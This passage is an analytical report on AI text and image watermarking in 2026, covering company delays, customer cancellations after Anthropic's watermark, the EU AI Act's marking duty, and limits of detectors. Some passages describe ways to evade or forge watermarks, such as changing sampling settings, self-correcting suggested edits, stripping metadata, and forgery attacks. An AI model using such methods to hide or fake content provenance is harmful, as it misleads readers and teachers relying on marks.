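The pattern fits the third explanation, but the sample is too small and too selective to prove it. The first version of Constitutional Classifiers is the only safeguard in the table that shipped quickly and was clearly a launch condition. Companies tend to publish a safety paper when they are close to using the method, which makes the short delays look shorter than they were. The slow cases are public mostly because journalists or former employees drew attention to them. The table can't include undisclosed cases, such as required safeguards that failed and delayed a product, or useful ones that a company shipped.

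Some delays also have more than one plausible cause. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) still lists accuracy and the cost of constant monitoring among the obstacles to wider use of probes. Google's text watermark is a well-known exception to the pattern. The company added it to Gemini in 2024, when no law required it and the chatbot could have launched without it.

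Cause and effect could also be reversed, because companies write their own safety policies and may prefer to require safeguards they expect to have ready. That seems unlikely for the first Constitutional Classifiers, because Anthropic set its weapons threshold before it had a classifier good enough to meet it. The concern is greater for policies that companies revise often.

### Why safety staff struggle to get work into products

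Research inside technology companies suggests how a tested mechanism ends up with no one responsible for it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found a gap between what companies promised and what product teams did. Teams organised their work around launches, so anything that might delay one had trouble getting attention. Companies set numerical goals, but ethical benefits are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations separated staff from the colleagues they had persuaded, and people who raised concerns often did so at personal risk.

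OpenAI's managers had a figure from the company's 2023 survey for how many users a watermark might put off. They had no comparable figure for its value to teachers or readers, who don't appear in ChatGPT's usage statistics. A manager who relied on the available numbers would have seen mostly drawbacks, even with nothing against watermarks.

An earlier interview study, *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* by Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021), found that companies often acted on such problems only after outside pressure, such as bad press or new regulation. OpenAI announced age prediction on the day of a Senate hearing, which seems to fit this pattern.

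Both studies are based on small groups of volunteers, and much of the work they describe concerned fairness in older kinds of AI. People whose proposals failed may also blame the organisation when the proposal was weak. Still, Ali and colleagues describe staff who had to persuade product teams to make time for them, whereas Anthropic transferred people from other teams to finish safeguards that the launch of Fable 5 needed.

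### The reply that safeguards should match the risk

Companies have a good answer to some of this criticism, which is that they have a limited number of safety engineers and should assign them to the worst dangers first. Anthropic says that more capable models warrant stronger protections, and it deliberately limited its ASL-3 measures for released models to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An AI-written essay that goes undetected does far less damage than a biological weapon. If a classifier makes such a weapon harder to build, refusing one request in 2,000 is justified.

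The fast cases can't show whether safeguards shipped quickly because the harm was severe or because the launch depended on them, since companies write launch conditions for the harms they consider most severe. Emotional reliance is a more informative case. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimates that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Santa Clara University cites 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's problems, and many of these people would have been unwell without it. But a product used by so many vulnerable people can do serious harm even if it makes only a small fraction of them worse.

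Such harm fits badly into the companies' definitions of severe risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chatbot that feeds delusions affects people one at a time, so a company can follow its rules on severe harm and still have no rule that makes anyone responsible for a case like Brooks's.

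The reply is also more convincing for safeguards that a company has yet to build than for those it has already built. Developing a new classifier takes engineers away from work on other risks, but OpenAI had already done much of the work on its watermark by 2023. Releasing it would have required more engineering and some continuing support, which is modest compared with a delay of more than three years.

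## Whether customers leave when one company goes first

OpenAI's managers could estimate how many customers they might lose by adding a watermark only from a survey. In August 2026, two months before OpenAI released textGrain, Anthropic announced that it would watermark all of Claude's text. This made it possible to compare the survey's prediction with what paying customers did.

### What Anthropic changed

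Anthropic first disclosed the watermark on a help page. On 12 August, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned communications staff that a press release they had written themselves could carry an AI signature if Claude had tidied or translated it. Two days later, Anthropic published a longer explanation. The watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, would appear in new models immediately and in older ones over the following months. It applied worldwide, in every Claude product, and customers could not turn it off.

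The explanation referred to "future Claude models", so the first people to cancel were probably reacting to the announcement, not to marked text they had received. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed the watermark in every model. Anthropic had also opened its detector to some business customers and to approved organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and schools.

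### The cancellations

Business Insider reported on 14 August that dozens of people had posted on X that they had cancelled Claude because of the watermark. It interviewed four of them, and some supplied proof, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). The customers used Claude for work such as coding, research and translation, and some worried that clients or employers would detect the watermark in their work.

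One of the four, Arturo Villarroya, works in public policy and had a plan that starts at $100 a month. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, he feared that Claude would leave a mark on his own writing even if it only checked the spelling or corrected the citations. He was moving to the coding tool Cursor and to Grok, the model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

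A few days after the announcement, Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations. The company had an interest in saying so. Businesses on long contracts could not have left yet, and a few hundred extra cancellations might not stand out from the usual number.

The posts on X are weak evidence too. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* pointed out that people regularly claim on X to be cancelling AI subscriptions, and that some who did so that week also blamed an unrelated newspaper article. Users had staged a similar revolt in April, when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, got worse for several weeks, and some customers told Fortune (2026) that they had cancelled. Anthropic's revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second.

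Some departing users said they were going to OpenAI's Codex, but they had other reasons to switch. In May, Anthropic had put the use of outside agent tools on a separate credit meter, which Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described as an opening for OpenAI to attract Claude's heaviest users. The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collected complaints that developers posted on the forum Hacker News in the week to 22 August, when the watermark was still news. Its summary lists usage limits, prices, unannounced model changes and unreliable desktop apps as reasons for switching, but not the watermark. A month later, InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026), a Ukrainian article, named the watermark as a main grievance, alongside usage limits and the restrictions on agents. Someone who left Claude for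 Codex that summer may have had any or several of these reasons.

### Spending and use after August

Better evidence comes from Ramp, which handles payments for more than 85,000 US businesses and counts how many of them pay each AI company. *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (SaaStr, 2026) gives the September figures, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the October figures. The August figures below are calculated from the monthly changes.

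| Share of businesses on Ramp | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any AI | 55.2% | 55.9% | 56.8% |
| Pay Anthropic | 43.6% | 43.8% | 44.8% |
| Pay OpenAI | 39.5% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Pay Anthropic, among those that pay for any AI | 79% | 78% | 79% |

If 30% of Anthropic's business customers had left, its share would have fallen to about 31%. Instead it rose slightly, in line with the overall growth in AI use. But Ramp still counts a company that cancels half its Claude subscriptions as a customer, and its figures leave out the individual subscribers who complained most loudly. SpaceXAI had the largest gain in October, up 2.2 percentage points to 6.3%. Some of its new customers may have shared Villarroya's reasons, but Kharazian attributes the gain to its coding product and a popular personal agent.

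Anthropic's revenue growth did slow after July. Revenue increased by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second, and SaaStr calculates that it grew by only 3 to 4% a month in August and September. By one estimate that SaaStr cites, price cuts account for about $600 million of the $1.44 billion difference between the two quarters' increases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests other causes, including unpopular models, the data retention terms for Fable and a strong new model from OpenAI, but does not list the watermark among them.

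These causes could easily hide a small effect of the watermark. A thousand subscribers cancelling the $100 plan would cost Anthropic $100,000 a month, or about 0.002% of its revenue. But a large effect is implausible. Individual subscribers could explain the remaining $840 million only if about five million of them on the $100 plan had left as soon as Anthropic announced the watermark, and Anthropic would almost certainly have noticed that in its cancellation figures. The firms on Ramp that spend the most on AI also cut their total AI spending per employee by 13% in August. If they had been leaving Claude over the watermark, they would more likely have moved the money to a rival.

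Revenue depends mostly on these large customers, since 1% of the businesses on Ramp account for 80% of the group's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Most business spending on AI comes from engineering teams, and code carries less of the watermark than prose. Some business customers may even benefit from the watermark. Borak (2026), in *Anthropic’s new watermarking could let AI businesses outsource EU compliance*, explains that companies building products on Claude could rely on Anthropic's mark to meet their own duties under the EU law.

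Developers' public work shows a similar pattern. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts code on GitHub that carries a coding tool's signature or another public sign of its use. Claude Code's share of the running total rose from 77% in Amplifying's August edition to 83% at the end of November, so it must have produced about nine-tenths of the work added in between. In the last four weeks of that period, weekly code changes submitted with Claude Code rose 19%, while those submitted with Codex fell 10%.

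We can learn little from these figures about the people most likely to object. Claude Code signs its work by default, so most of the developers in the count were already publicly disclosing that they used it. The count also misses work that people do with Codex from the command line, so it can't measure how many switched to Codex.

### Why Gemini's watermark caused no revolt

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, and Mowshowitz notes that nobody got angry at Google over it. Google announced the watermark, but few users seem to have noticed.

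Gemini's users didn't know about the watermark, so their lack of objection doesn't show how informed customers would react. It does suggest that the marked text itself drives few people away, which fits Google's finding that users rated marked and unmarked answers equally. If a watermark does make customers leave, it is because they know about it.

There were other differences besides publicity. Anthropic's warning about proofread text gave honest users a reason to worry. The company also told customers everywhere that it was acting because of a European law, and one user on X asked why someone outside the EU should have their work marked. Mowshowitz thinks the anger came mainly from hostility to Anthropic, and that the company became a target by being the first to announce a watermark under the EU's code. He also cites a quick survey in which most of the concern was about whether the method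 left quality unchanged. Customers may stop worrying about quality once they have used marked text for a while, but those who want to hide their use of AI have a more lasting reason to leave.

OpenAI could have followed Google's example in 2024 and released its watermark with little publicity. It would probably have lost few customers at first, but this would only have delayed much of the commercial risk until a detector was widely available. The same applies to Claude. Few people could run Anthropic's detector in the autumn of 2026, so few customers had yet been caught by a client or teacher using it. Customers may react more strongly to being caught than they did to the announcement.

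### What users said in 2023 and did in 2026

The figures for Claude show nothing close to the nearly 30% in OpenAI's survey, but the two measure different things. The survey asked about using ChatGPT less, and someone who uses a chatbot less may keep paying for it, in which case they would appear in neither the cancellations nor Ramp's count.

The survey could have overstated departures because its question was hypothetical. Respondents could express disapproval of watermarks without giving anything up, whereas a Claude customer who left in 2026 had to learn another tool and perhaps accept a worse model. Bratton, in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*, found that Claude Code was holding its lead even though customers were complaining about high prices. If they stayed despite the prices, an invisible mark was unlikely to make many of them leave.

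The survey also described a rival that didn't watermark its text, whereas Claude's customers in August 2026 had reason to expect that other companies would start doing so. Goedecke, in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, predicted no mass exodus, partly because every AI company would have to mark its text to keep selling in the EU. Mowshowitz told users who wanted to avoid a watermark that switching to ChatGPT wouldn't help, since its text would be marked too. That customers stayed in August is therefore only weak evidence of what they would do if a rival's text remained unmarked.

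That changed on 5 October, when OpenAI turned on textGrain by default only in the EU. An American who disliked Claude's watermark could now switch to ChatGPT and get unmarked text, much as in the survey's scenario. Ramp's October figures cover this situation because its customers are US businesses. The share paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points that month and the share paying OpenAI did not change, but spending on tokens grew faster at OpenAI (2.1%) than at Anthropic (0.5%). These figures show no rush to the unmarked product, though one month is a short time for a business to change suppliers.

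### How much the estimate should fall

A loss close to 30% now looks very unlikely for a company whose rivals are expected to follow. The net loss among business customers was probably close to zero. A few per cent of individual subscribers could have left without affecting the public figures, and the only evidence against that is Anthropic's own statement from the first week.

The estimate for OpenAI in 2023 should fall by less. No rival had promised a watermark then, and no EU deadline was close. ChatGPT probably also had a larger share of users, such as students, who wanted to pass off its prose as their own than Claude, which gets much of its revenue from programmers. OpenAI's managers may have overestimated how many customers they would lose, but the survey was the best evidence they had, so fear of that loss could still have driven their decision.

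Anthropic and OpenAI have data that would give a much better answer. OpenAI could compare customer retention inside and outside the EU before and after the October launch. If watermarks drive people away, retention should have worsened in the EU relative to other regions. Anthropic could look for the opposite pattern, because after 5 October its customers outside the EU could switch to a rival without watermarks and those inside could not.

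Anthropic could also look at use by model version. For part of the autumn it sold models with and without the watermark at the same time, and it added the watermark to the older ones later. If use of an older model dropped just after it gained the watermark, and nothing else about the model had changed, that would be some evidence that customers were avoiding the watermark. On six of the older models, the watermark may not work reliably when a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. If more customers began to change those settings after August, some of them were probably trying to avoid the watermark without leaving Claude.

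## Whether better technology or the law brought about the releases

Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026 and OpenAI followed in October, about two years after Google began marking Gemini's text. In the meantime, watermarks had improved, and companies serving the European Union had become legally required to mark AI-generated text. If better technology brought about the releases, companies should have started marking text soon after the technical advances, wherever they sell their products. If the law did, the releases should cluster around its deadlines and be limited to the EU.

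### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to mark the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate, so that software can recognise the content as artificial. Providers are companies that offer an AI system under their own name. The European Commission explains that the marking must be effective, robust, reliable and able to work across different companies' tools, but only as far as is technically feasible. Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

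The law does not require watermarks. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, note that the law's preamble also lists metadata, logs and digital fingerprints as possible methods. They add that the duty applies to AI systems, such as an app or a website, not to the models behind them. It covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems or the output, and open-source systems are not exempt.

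Other parts of Article 50 require organisations that use AI systems, such as publishers, to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The marking duty began on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU had published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market, so that they could adapt "without disrupting the market". The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems for longer, to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because technical standards were late.

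The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. 3% of that is about $1 billion, which is what 830,000 subscribers to its $100-a-month plan pay in a year. Regulators may never impose the maximum, but the threat of a fine that large can outweigh the loss of many customers.

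### The Code of Practice

Article 50(2) doesn't specify how robust a mark must be or how long a text must be to need one. Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in such details, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. The European Commission counted 266 signatories on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others only use AI, such as the National Bank of Romania, which signed the section on labelling.

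A company that signs can point to the code's measures to show that it complies with the law, while one that doesn't must convince the authorities that its own methods are good enough. Under the July regulation, however, the code creates no legal presumption that a signatory complies.

The code sets a threshold of 200 tokens for text, or roughly 150 words. Uuk relays that Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting, said the drafters had discussed the figure with major providers and that a watermark reduces quality only in very short texts. For a watermark that preserves the model's probabilities, weak detection in short texts is a better reason for a threshold than reduced quality.

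### Who met the December deadline

The clearest public evidence comes from Anthropic, whose help page lists text watermarks for 19 models, including Opus 3 from 2024. Six of the 19 may not mark text reliably at every setting. Google had marked Gemini's text long before the deadline.

It is less certain that OpenAI met the 2 December deadline. In October it planned to turn on the watermark in the EU within weeks, which would have been in time, but the plan alone doesn't show that every eligible answer carried the mark by then. Meta and Mistral have both described their own text watermarks, though not all their products necessarily use one.

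SpaceXAI, Amazon and the image company Midjourney were not on the Commission's list of signatories in November. Not signing doesn't break the law, and they may mark their output in other ways, but they have to justify those methods themselves.

Companies can also disagree about which deadline applies. The extra four months are for "systems" that were on the market before August. Anthropic went by the age of the model and promised that every Claude model launched in the EU from 2 August would mark its text from the first day. ChatGPT and Codex are older products that receive new models, and a company could argue that a new model doesn't turn an old product into a new system. OpenAI's October launch was eight weeks early on that reading, but on Anthropic's reading, any model OpenAI had added since 2 August should already have been marking its text.

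### Evidence that the law set the date

Both companies cite the law as their reason. Anthropic wrote that it was adding the watermark "to comply with the EU AI Act", and OpenAI used the same words to explain extending its marks to text. These statements are weak evidence on their own, because a company that adds an unpopular feature has an incentive to blame a government.

The dates are more informative.

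| Release | Date | Where | EU duty at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds signed metadata to images | 2024 | No regional limit announced | About two years away |
| Google marks Gemini's text | 2024 | All Gemini text models | About two years away |
| OpenAI adds SynthID to images | 19 May 2026 | No regional limit announced | 11 weeks away |
| OpenAI adds SynthID to audio | 31 July 2026 | No regional limit announced | 2 days away |
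| Anthropic announces a watermark for text | August 2026 | Worldwide | In force for new systems |
| OpenAI announces textGrain | 5 October 2026 | Default in the EU, option for API customers worldwide | In force for new systems, 8 weeks away for older ones |

OpenAI's first text watermark was ready by about mid-2023. If a release had been equally likely in each of the 41 months from July 2023 to November 2026, the chance of it falling in the last four, between the two legal deadlines, would have been about 10%. The real chance was somewhat higher, because improving technology makes a later release more likely than an early one. But Anthropic's announcement fell in the same four months, and the chance of both falling there by coincidence is lower than the chance for either alone.

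Technology explains little about Anthropic's timing. The company adapted a method that Google had published in 2024, and InfoQ (2026) notes that Google had also released code for it that anyone could use. Anthropic could have started on a similar watermark well before 2026, and it credits no recent technical advance in its explanation.

OpenAI has a better claim to have waited for the technology to improve. It said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, that it was working to extend its marks to text "as standards and tooling continue to mature". It released textGrain nine weeks later, and textGrain does address the loss of variety under Aaronson's scheme. But OpenAI still described text watermarking as early and limited, and said that views about its benefits and responsible uses "are still developing". If OpenAI had been waiting only for the technology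 to mature, it would have had little reason to release textGrain at that stage.

### Why the EU border matters

OpenAI's decision to make textGrain the default only in the EU is the best single piece of evidence that the law brought about the releases. ChatGPT users in Paris and Chicago can put the same question to the same model, so a watermark that is technically good enough for one is good enough for the other.

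The law is a simpler explanation for OpenAI's choice of the EU than the company's own, which is that starting in one region lets it learn from real use. Launching a new feature gradually is reasonable, but a company that wanted only a trial could have marked a random share of answers everywhere, as Google did with Gemini. That would also have been a better experiment, because the marked and unmarked groups would have been alike.

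California offers a partial comparison. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires large providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to give the public a free tool for checking them. As Aaronson notes, the act exempts text. OpenAI also treats text differently in California. It marks images and audio and lets anyone check them, but it leaves textGrain off by default and restricts access to the detector.

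The comparison is clearer for text than for images. OpenAI was already adding metadata to images in 2024, before the EU or California required it, so the match between its practice and the law may be a coincidence. For text, the EU had a rule and California didn't, and only EU users of ChatGPT got a default watermark. However, text from Claude and Gemini is also marked in California, where no rule required it.

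Anthropic's worldwide watermark looks like an exception to the legal explanation, because it goes far beyond what EU law requires. The company's reason is practical. It says it can't yet reliably limit the mark by region and will keep looking at other approaches. Anthropic applies the watermark in the model itself, whichever product the customer uses, and also sells Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A business in Brazil may use Claude through one of these services and then send the text to readers in Spain.

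OpenAI avoids most of this problem by turning watermarking on by default only in its own products and letting API customers choose whether to use it, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*. A business that builds an app with the API under its own name is also a provider under the AI Act, so it must itself mark the app's output. Because API customers can turn on watermarking worldwide, such a business can comply wherever it is based.

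If Anthropic finds a reliable way to separate regions, it could stop watermarking text outside the EU. Its worldwide release therefore isn't good evidence that it would have added a watermark without the law.

Technology still mattered, because without it the law would have required much less. The law requires providers to do only what is technically feasible, judged partly by the state of the art. In 2022 a company could have argued that no large product had a text watermark. That argument became much harder to make after Google put one into Gemini and published the method. Google's voluntary release may therefore have raised the standard its competitors later had to meet.

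### Marks that came before the duty

Google's text watermark is the best evidence against a purely legal explanation, because the company announced it in May 2024, more than two years before the duty began. But EU negotiators had already reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, so Google could have been preparing for the law.

But Anthropic and OpenAI could see the same law coming and waited until 2026, so the approaching deadline can't explain why Google acted so much earlier. Google must have faced smaller drawbacks, benefited more or believed more strongly in the technology.

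Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest two benefits for companies of Google's size. Models can get worse when trained on AI-generated content, so a company that trains large models gains from being able to recognise it. Social media companies may also be liable under EU law for content that creates risks for society, which gives them a reason to mark it and limit its spread. Google trains models and owns YouTube, so both benefits could apply to it, although the researchers were writing about images. Google's restricted detector also lowered the risk of losing customers.

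OpenAI's early marking of images supports the same conclusion. In 2024 the company also joined the steering committee of the group behind C2PA, and it has used visible watermarks in its video generator Sora and an audio watermark in its Voice Engine. It marked the kinds of content where customers had less reason to object. If it had simply been preparing for the law, it should have been willing to mark text too, because Article 50(2) covers text as well as images.

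The law may explain later improvements to OpenAI's image marks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (July 2025), a comparison of AI companies, listed only C2PA metadata for OpenAI and described it as trivial to remove. The law requires marks to be robust as far as is feasible. OpenAI added the more durable SynthID watermark 11 weeks before that duty began and extended it to audio two days before.

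OpenAI presented these steps as a continuation of its earlier work. In *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (June 2026), it backed the code and pointed to years of research on marking. Both accounts can be true, since a company can want to improve a feature but finish it only when a deadline arrives. OpenAI would probably have marked its images in some form without the AI Act, but perhaps not as robustly or as soon.

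### Fifty image generators before the law applied

Evidence about a few large companies doesn't show what the rest of the market did. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators more than a year before the duty began. They looked for machine-readable marks in the images and visible labels on deepfakes, and published their detection software so others could repeat the check.

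They grouped the systems by how each product related to the model behind it. Some companies run apps on their own models, while others use someone else's. The distinction matters because the law makes an app's provider responsible for making sure its images carry a mark, even if another company built the model. This applies even though Google, Meta, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs had all built or adopted invisible watermarks for at least some of their image models.

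Only 19 of the 50 generators (38%) had adequate machine-readable marking, and only four (8%) had adequate deepfake labels. The researchers counted a label only if it was in the image itself, because a notice elsewhere in the app is lost when someone shares the image.

Rijsbosch and colleagues describe the techniques for marking images as well developed, yet most of the generators they examined lacked adequate marking. This counts against the view that companies were waiting for better technology. They also point out that providers often want to let customers make images with no sign of their origin, which again suggests a commercial explanation.

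The lower figure for labels fits that explanation too, since everyone who sees the picture sees the label. Another possible cause is that some generator providers considered labelling their customers' job, because the law places that duty on whoever uses the system to publish a deepfake. Neither figure measures compliance, because neither duty applied yet.

A new count with the same software would be one of the best tests of the law, especially if researchers checked each generator from inside and outside the EU. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of generators marked their images for EU users and 50% did for users elsewhere. The gap of 30 percentage points would roughly estimate the law's effect in the EU. The rise from 38% to 50% elsewhere could come from better technology, from customer pressure, or from companies like Anthropic that apply one policy everywhere.

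### Objections to the mandate

People who accept that the law brought about the releases may still object to the law, for example on the grounds that Europe has set a rule for everyone. An American who uses Claude gets marked text because of a law that no American legislator voted on, and some customers objected to that. But the law doesn't require Anthropic to mark text that has no connection with the EU, and OpenAI's regional default shows that a company can apply the rule more narrowly, at least in its own apps. The worldwide effect on Claude's users comes from Anthropic's product design as much as from the law.

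Open models are a harder problem because people can run them at home without a watermark. A company that offers an open-source system in the EU has to mark the system's output, but this duty doesn't apply to a model by itself, and private users have no duties under the Act. A developer can include a watermark, but a user who controls the software can usually remove the watermarking step. The law therefore mostly affects people who use commercial products, who are probably the large majority of users.

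Danylo Yakymenko, a reader of Aaronson's blog, worries that the large American AI companies could use watermark rules to strengthen their hold on the market. There is some basis for this. The drafters discussed the code's threshold for text with major providers, OpenAI helped develop the code, and a small company that prefers another method has to spend time defending it. But about half of the organisations that had signed by the end of July were small, recently founded companies, and any developer can use Google's free code.

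Another criticism is that companies can comply without telling people that content is AI-generated. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". Ball previously worked with automatic checks that confirmed that each page of a software manual was well formed and had working links, but couldn't measure whether a reader would understand it. Similarly, a provider can mark every image as the law requires, and a person who receives one in a group chat still won't know that a machine made it.

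Article 50 requires visible labels on deepfakes and some published text, but this leaves large gaps. A student's essay doesn't need a label because it isn't a publication on a matter of public interest. A newspaper doesn't have to label an AI-written article if an editor checks it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. In both cases the hidden mark may be the only sign of the text's origin, and the reader needs access to a detector to find it.

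## Whether a released mechanism does its job

A hidden mark becomes useful when someone can read it and the result reaches the person who needs it. In early December 2026, a teacher in Paris who suspected ChatGPT had written a student's essay still couldn't check it for textGrain.

### Who can use the detectors

Google's detector for its text watermark was less accessible than the public tool Mowshowitz described in August 2026. In 2025, Google's *SynthID Detector* introduced a web portal that accepted text, images, audio and video, but only early testers could use it, and journalists and researchers had to join a waiting list. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google opened the portal to everyone on 7 October 2026, but only for images, video and audio.

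The public has no tool for checking Gemini's text for a SynthID watermark, according to a reply on Google's behalf in the developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* Google has published an open-source text detector, but it works only for people who run their own model with their own watermarking keys. Google is developing text detection for its cloud customers and has given no release date.

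The thread also shows how little customers can find out without a detector. The developer of a small European game needed to know whether text from Gemini's API carried a watermark, because EU law required a machine-readable mark on the game's text. The first person to reply said that it didn't and that Google had no plans to add one, but later apologised and said that it did. The developer had already searched one of Gemini's responses for metadata and found none, but had no way to test the words themselves for a watermark.

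The table shows who could use each company's detection tools in early December 2026.

| Company | Images and other media | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Anyone, for images, video and audio | No public tool for Gemini's text |
| OpenAI | Anyone, for images and audio | Approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case |
| Anthropic | Anyone, for files with Content Credentials | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and schools, and some business customers |

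OpenAI gives the most specific reason for restricting its text detector, which is that the detector might miss watermarks or raise false alarms. Anthropic ties its list of eligible organisations to its commitments under the EU's Code of Practice and plans to widen access.

There is also a security reason for restricting access. As Mowshowitz points out, a person trying to remove a watermark can use an open detector to check whether the attempt worked. But restricted access removes the benefit Aaronson's academic colleagues were asking for, and it doesn't stop teachers from looking for AI text with style-based detectors, whose mistakes have nothing to do with any watermark. Anthropic's arrangement is a reasonable compromise, because a university can apply for access and train a few people to interpret the results.

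Even with access, a school would need a separate detector for each company, because Anthropic's key can't identify another company's text. If three detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written essays, and their errors were independent, at least one detector would flag about 3% of those essays. Images are easier to check because several companies share one technology. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the public portal also recognises images, video and audio from OpenAI, the chip company NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and will soon add Apple.

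A public detector can still work badly. In August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies with AI products, including Google, Meta, Midjourney and TikTok. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. A detector failed this standard if it missed a single image, so the other five may still be useful. The test took place before Google opened its portal and before the EU's December deadline for older systems.

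### One image's path from ChatGPT to a viewer

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street and posts it during a real storm. OpenAI attaches a C2PA record to the file, which can include the name of the tool and the time of creation, and puts an invisible SynthID watermark in the picture itself. The record can be missing from the start, because OpenAI doesn't support it in every product, file type and export method. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that many other companies' image generators didn't adequately mark their images.

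The record is next at risk when the user saves the picture. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and editing the picture or converting it to another format can remove the record too. People do these things every day without intending to deceive anyone.

The user then uploads the picture to a social platform. Platforms often resize and compress images, which can remove the record. OpenAI had its products certified as conforming to the C2PA standard so that platforms could trust its records and pass them on, but certification doesn't oblige platforms to do either.

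If the record survives the upload, the platform's software still has to read it, and the platform has to decide whether to show viewers a label. Someone scrolling past is unlikely to notice a label in a menu or a long description.

A viewer who sees no label but is suspicious can download the picture and upload it to OpenAI's or Google's checking page. The download may remove the record too. The watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture, although compression and cropping can weaken it. The check only helps viewers who are already suspicious and know where to go. Since October 2026, Google's portal has made it easier for people who don't know which company's generator made the picture.

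In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora, including its Content Credentials, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and viewers had to open the description to see the disclosure. In an audit that autumn, Indicator posted AI-generated content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of the posts.

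The Post's test used a single video, so it can't give a reliable failure rate. But the video still had its record when it reached the platforms, so the failures occurred there and not in the generator. Indicator's audit covered more posts but can't separate the causes as clearly, because a label may be missing if the generator added no mark or if the platform removed or ignored it. Both tests predate the legal duties of August 2026, and platforms may have improved since the tests.

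### What a positive result shows

A positive result for a text shows that a model probably chose many of the words, not whose ideas they express.

Anthropic's help page lists proofreading among the uses that can leave a mark on a person's work, while its longer explanation says that light corrections may leave too little to detect. The two statements are compatible because the strength of the mark depends on how many words Claude chooses.

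Aaronson's scoring method gives a rough idea of how much easier it is to detect a watermark when Claude translates an essay than when it corrects a few words, although Claude's watermark uses another method. Each choice between two equally likely words adds about half a point to the expected score. The score of a 400-token essay varies by chance with a standard deviation of 20 points. If Claude corrects 20 words and each correction is such a choice, the watermark adds about 10 points, too little to distinguish from chance. If Claude translates the whole essay and half of the 400 tokens are such choices, the watermark adds about 100 points, or five standard deviations.

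A researcher who has Claude translate a paper they wrote in Portuguese would therefore get a strong positive result, even though all the findings and arguments are their own, while someone who asks Claude for an argument and writes it up alone would get no positive result. Todd Carpenter, who heads the US standards organisation NISO, warns in The Scholarly Kitchen that a yes-or-no flag hides such differences and encourages snap judgments. He used speech recognition, automatic spelling correction and Claude for fact-checking, among other AI tools, on his own article, and says that none of them wrote the text in the usual sense.

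A detector also can't identify when an author is openly quoting an AI. Mowshowitz expects some watermark in his own posts because he quotes Claude and people who use it. Users who want to keep the watermark out of their own writing can ask Claude to point out errors and then correct the errors themselves.

Someone could also forge a watermark. In work presented in 2024 and cited in United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, ETH Zurich researchers put false watermarks on human-written text with a success rate of over 80%, for less than $50. They attacked earlier watermarks, so their figures may not apply to Claude's or OpenAI's. But the possibility of forgery is a good reason not to treat a positive result as proof when someone has a motive to frame the writer.

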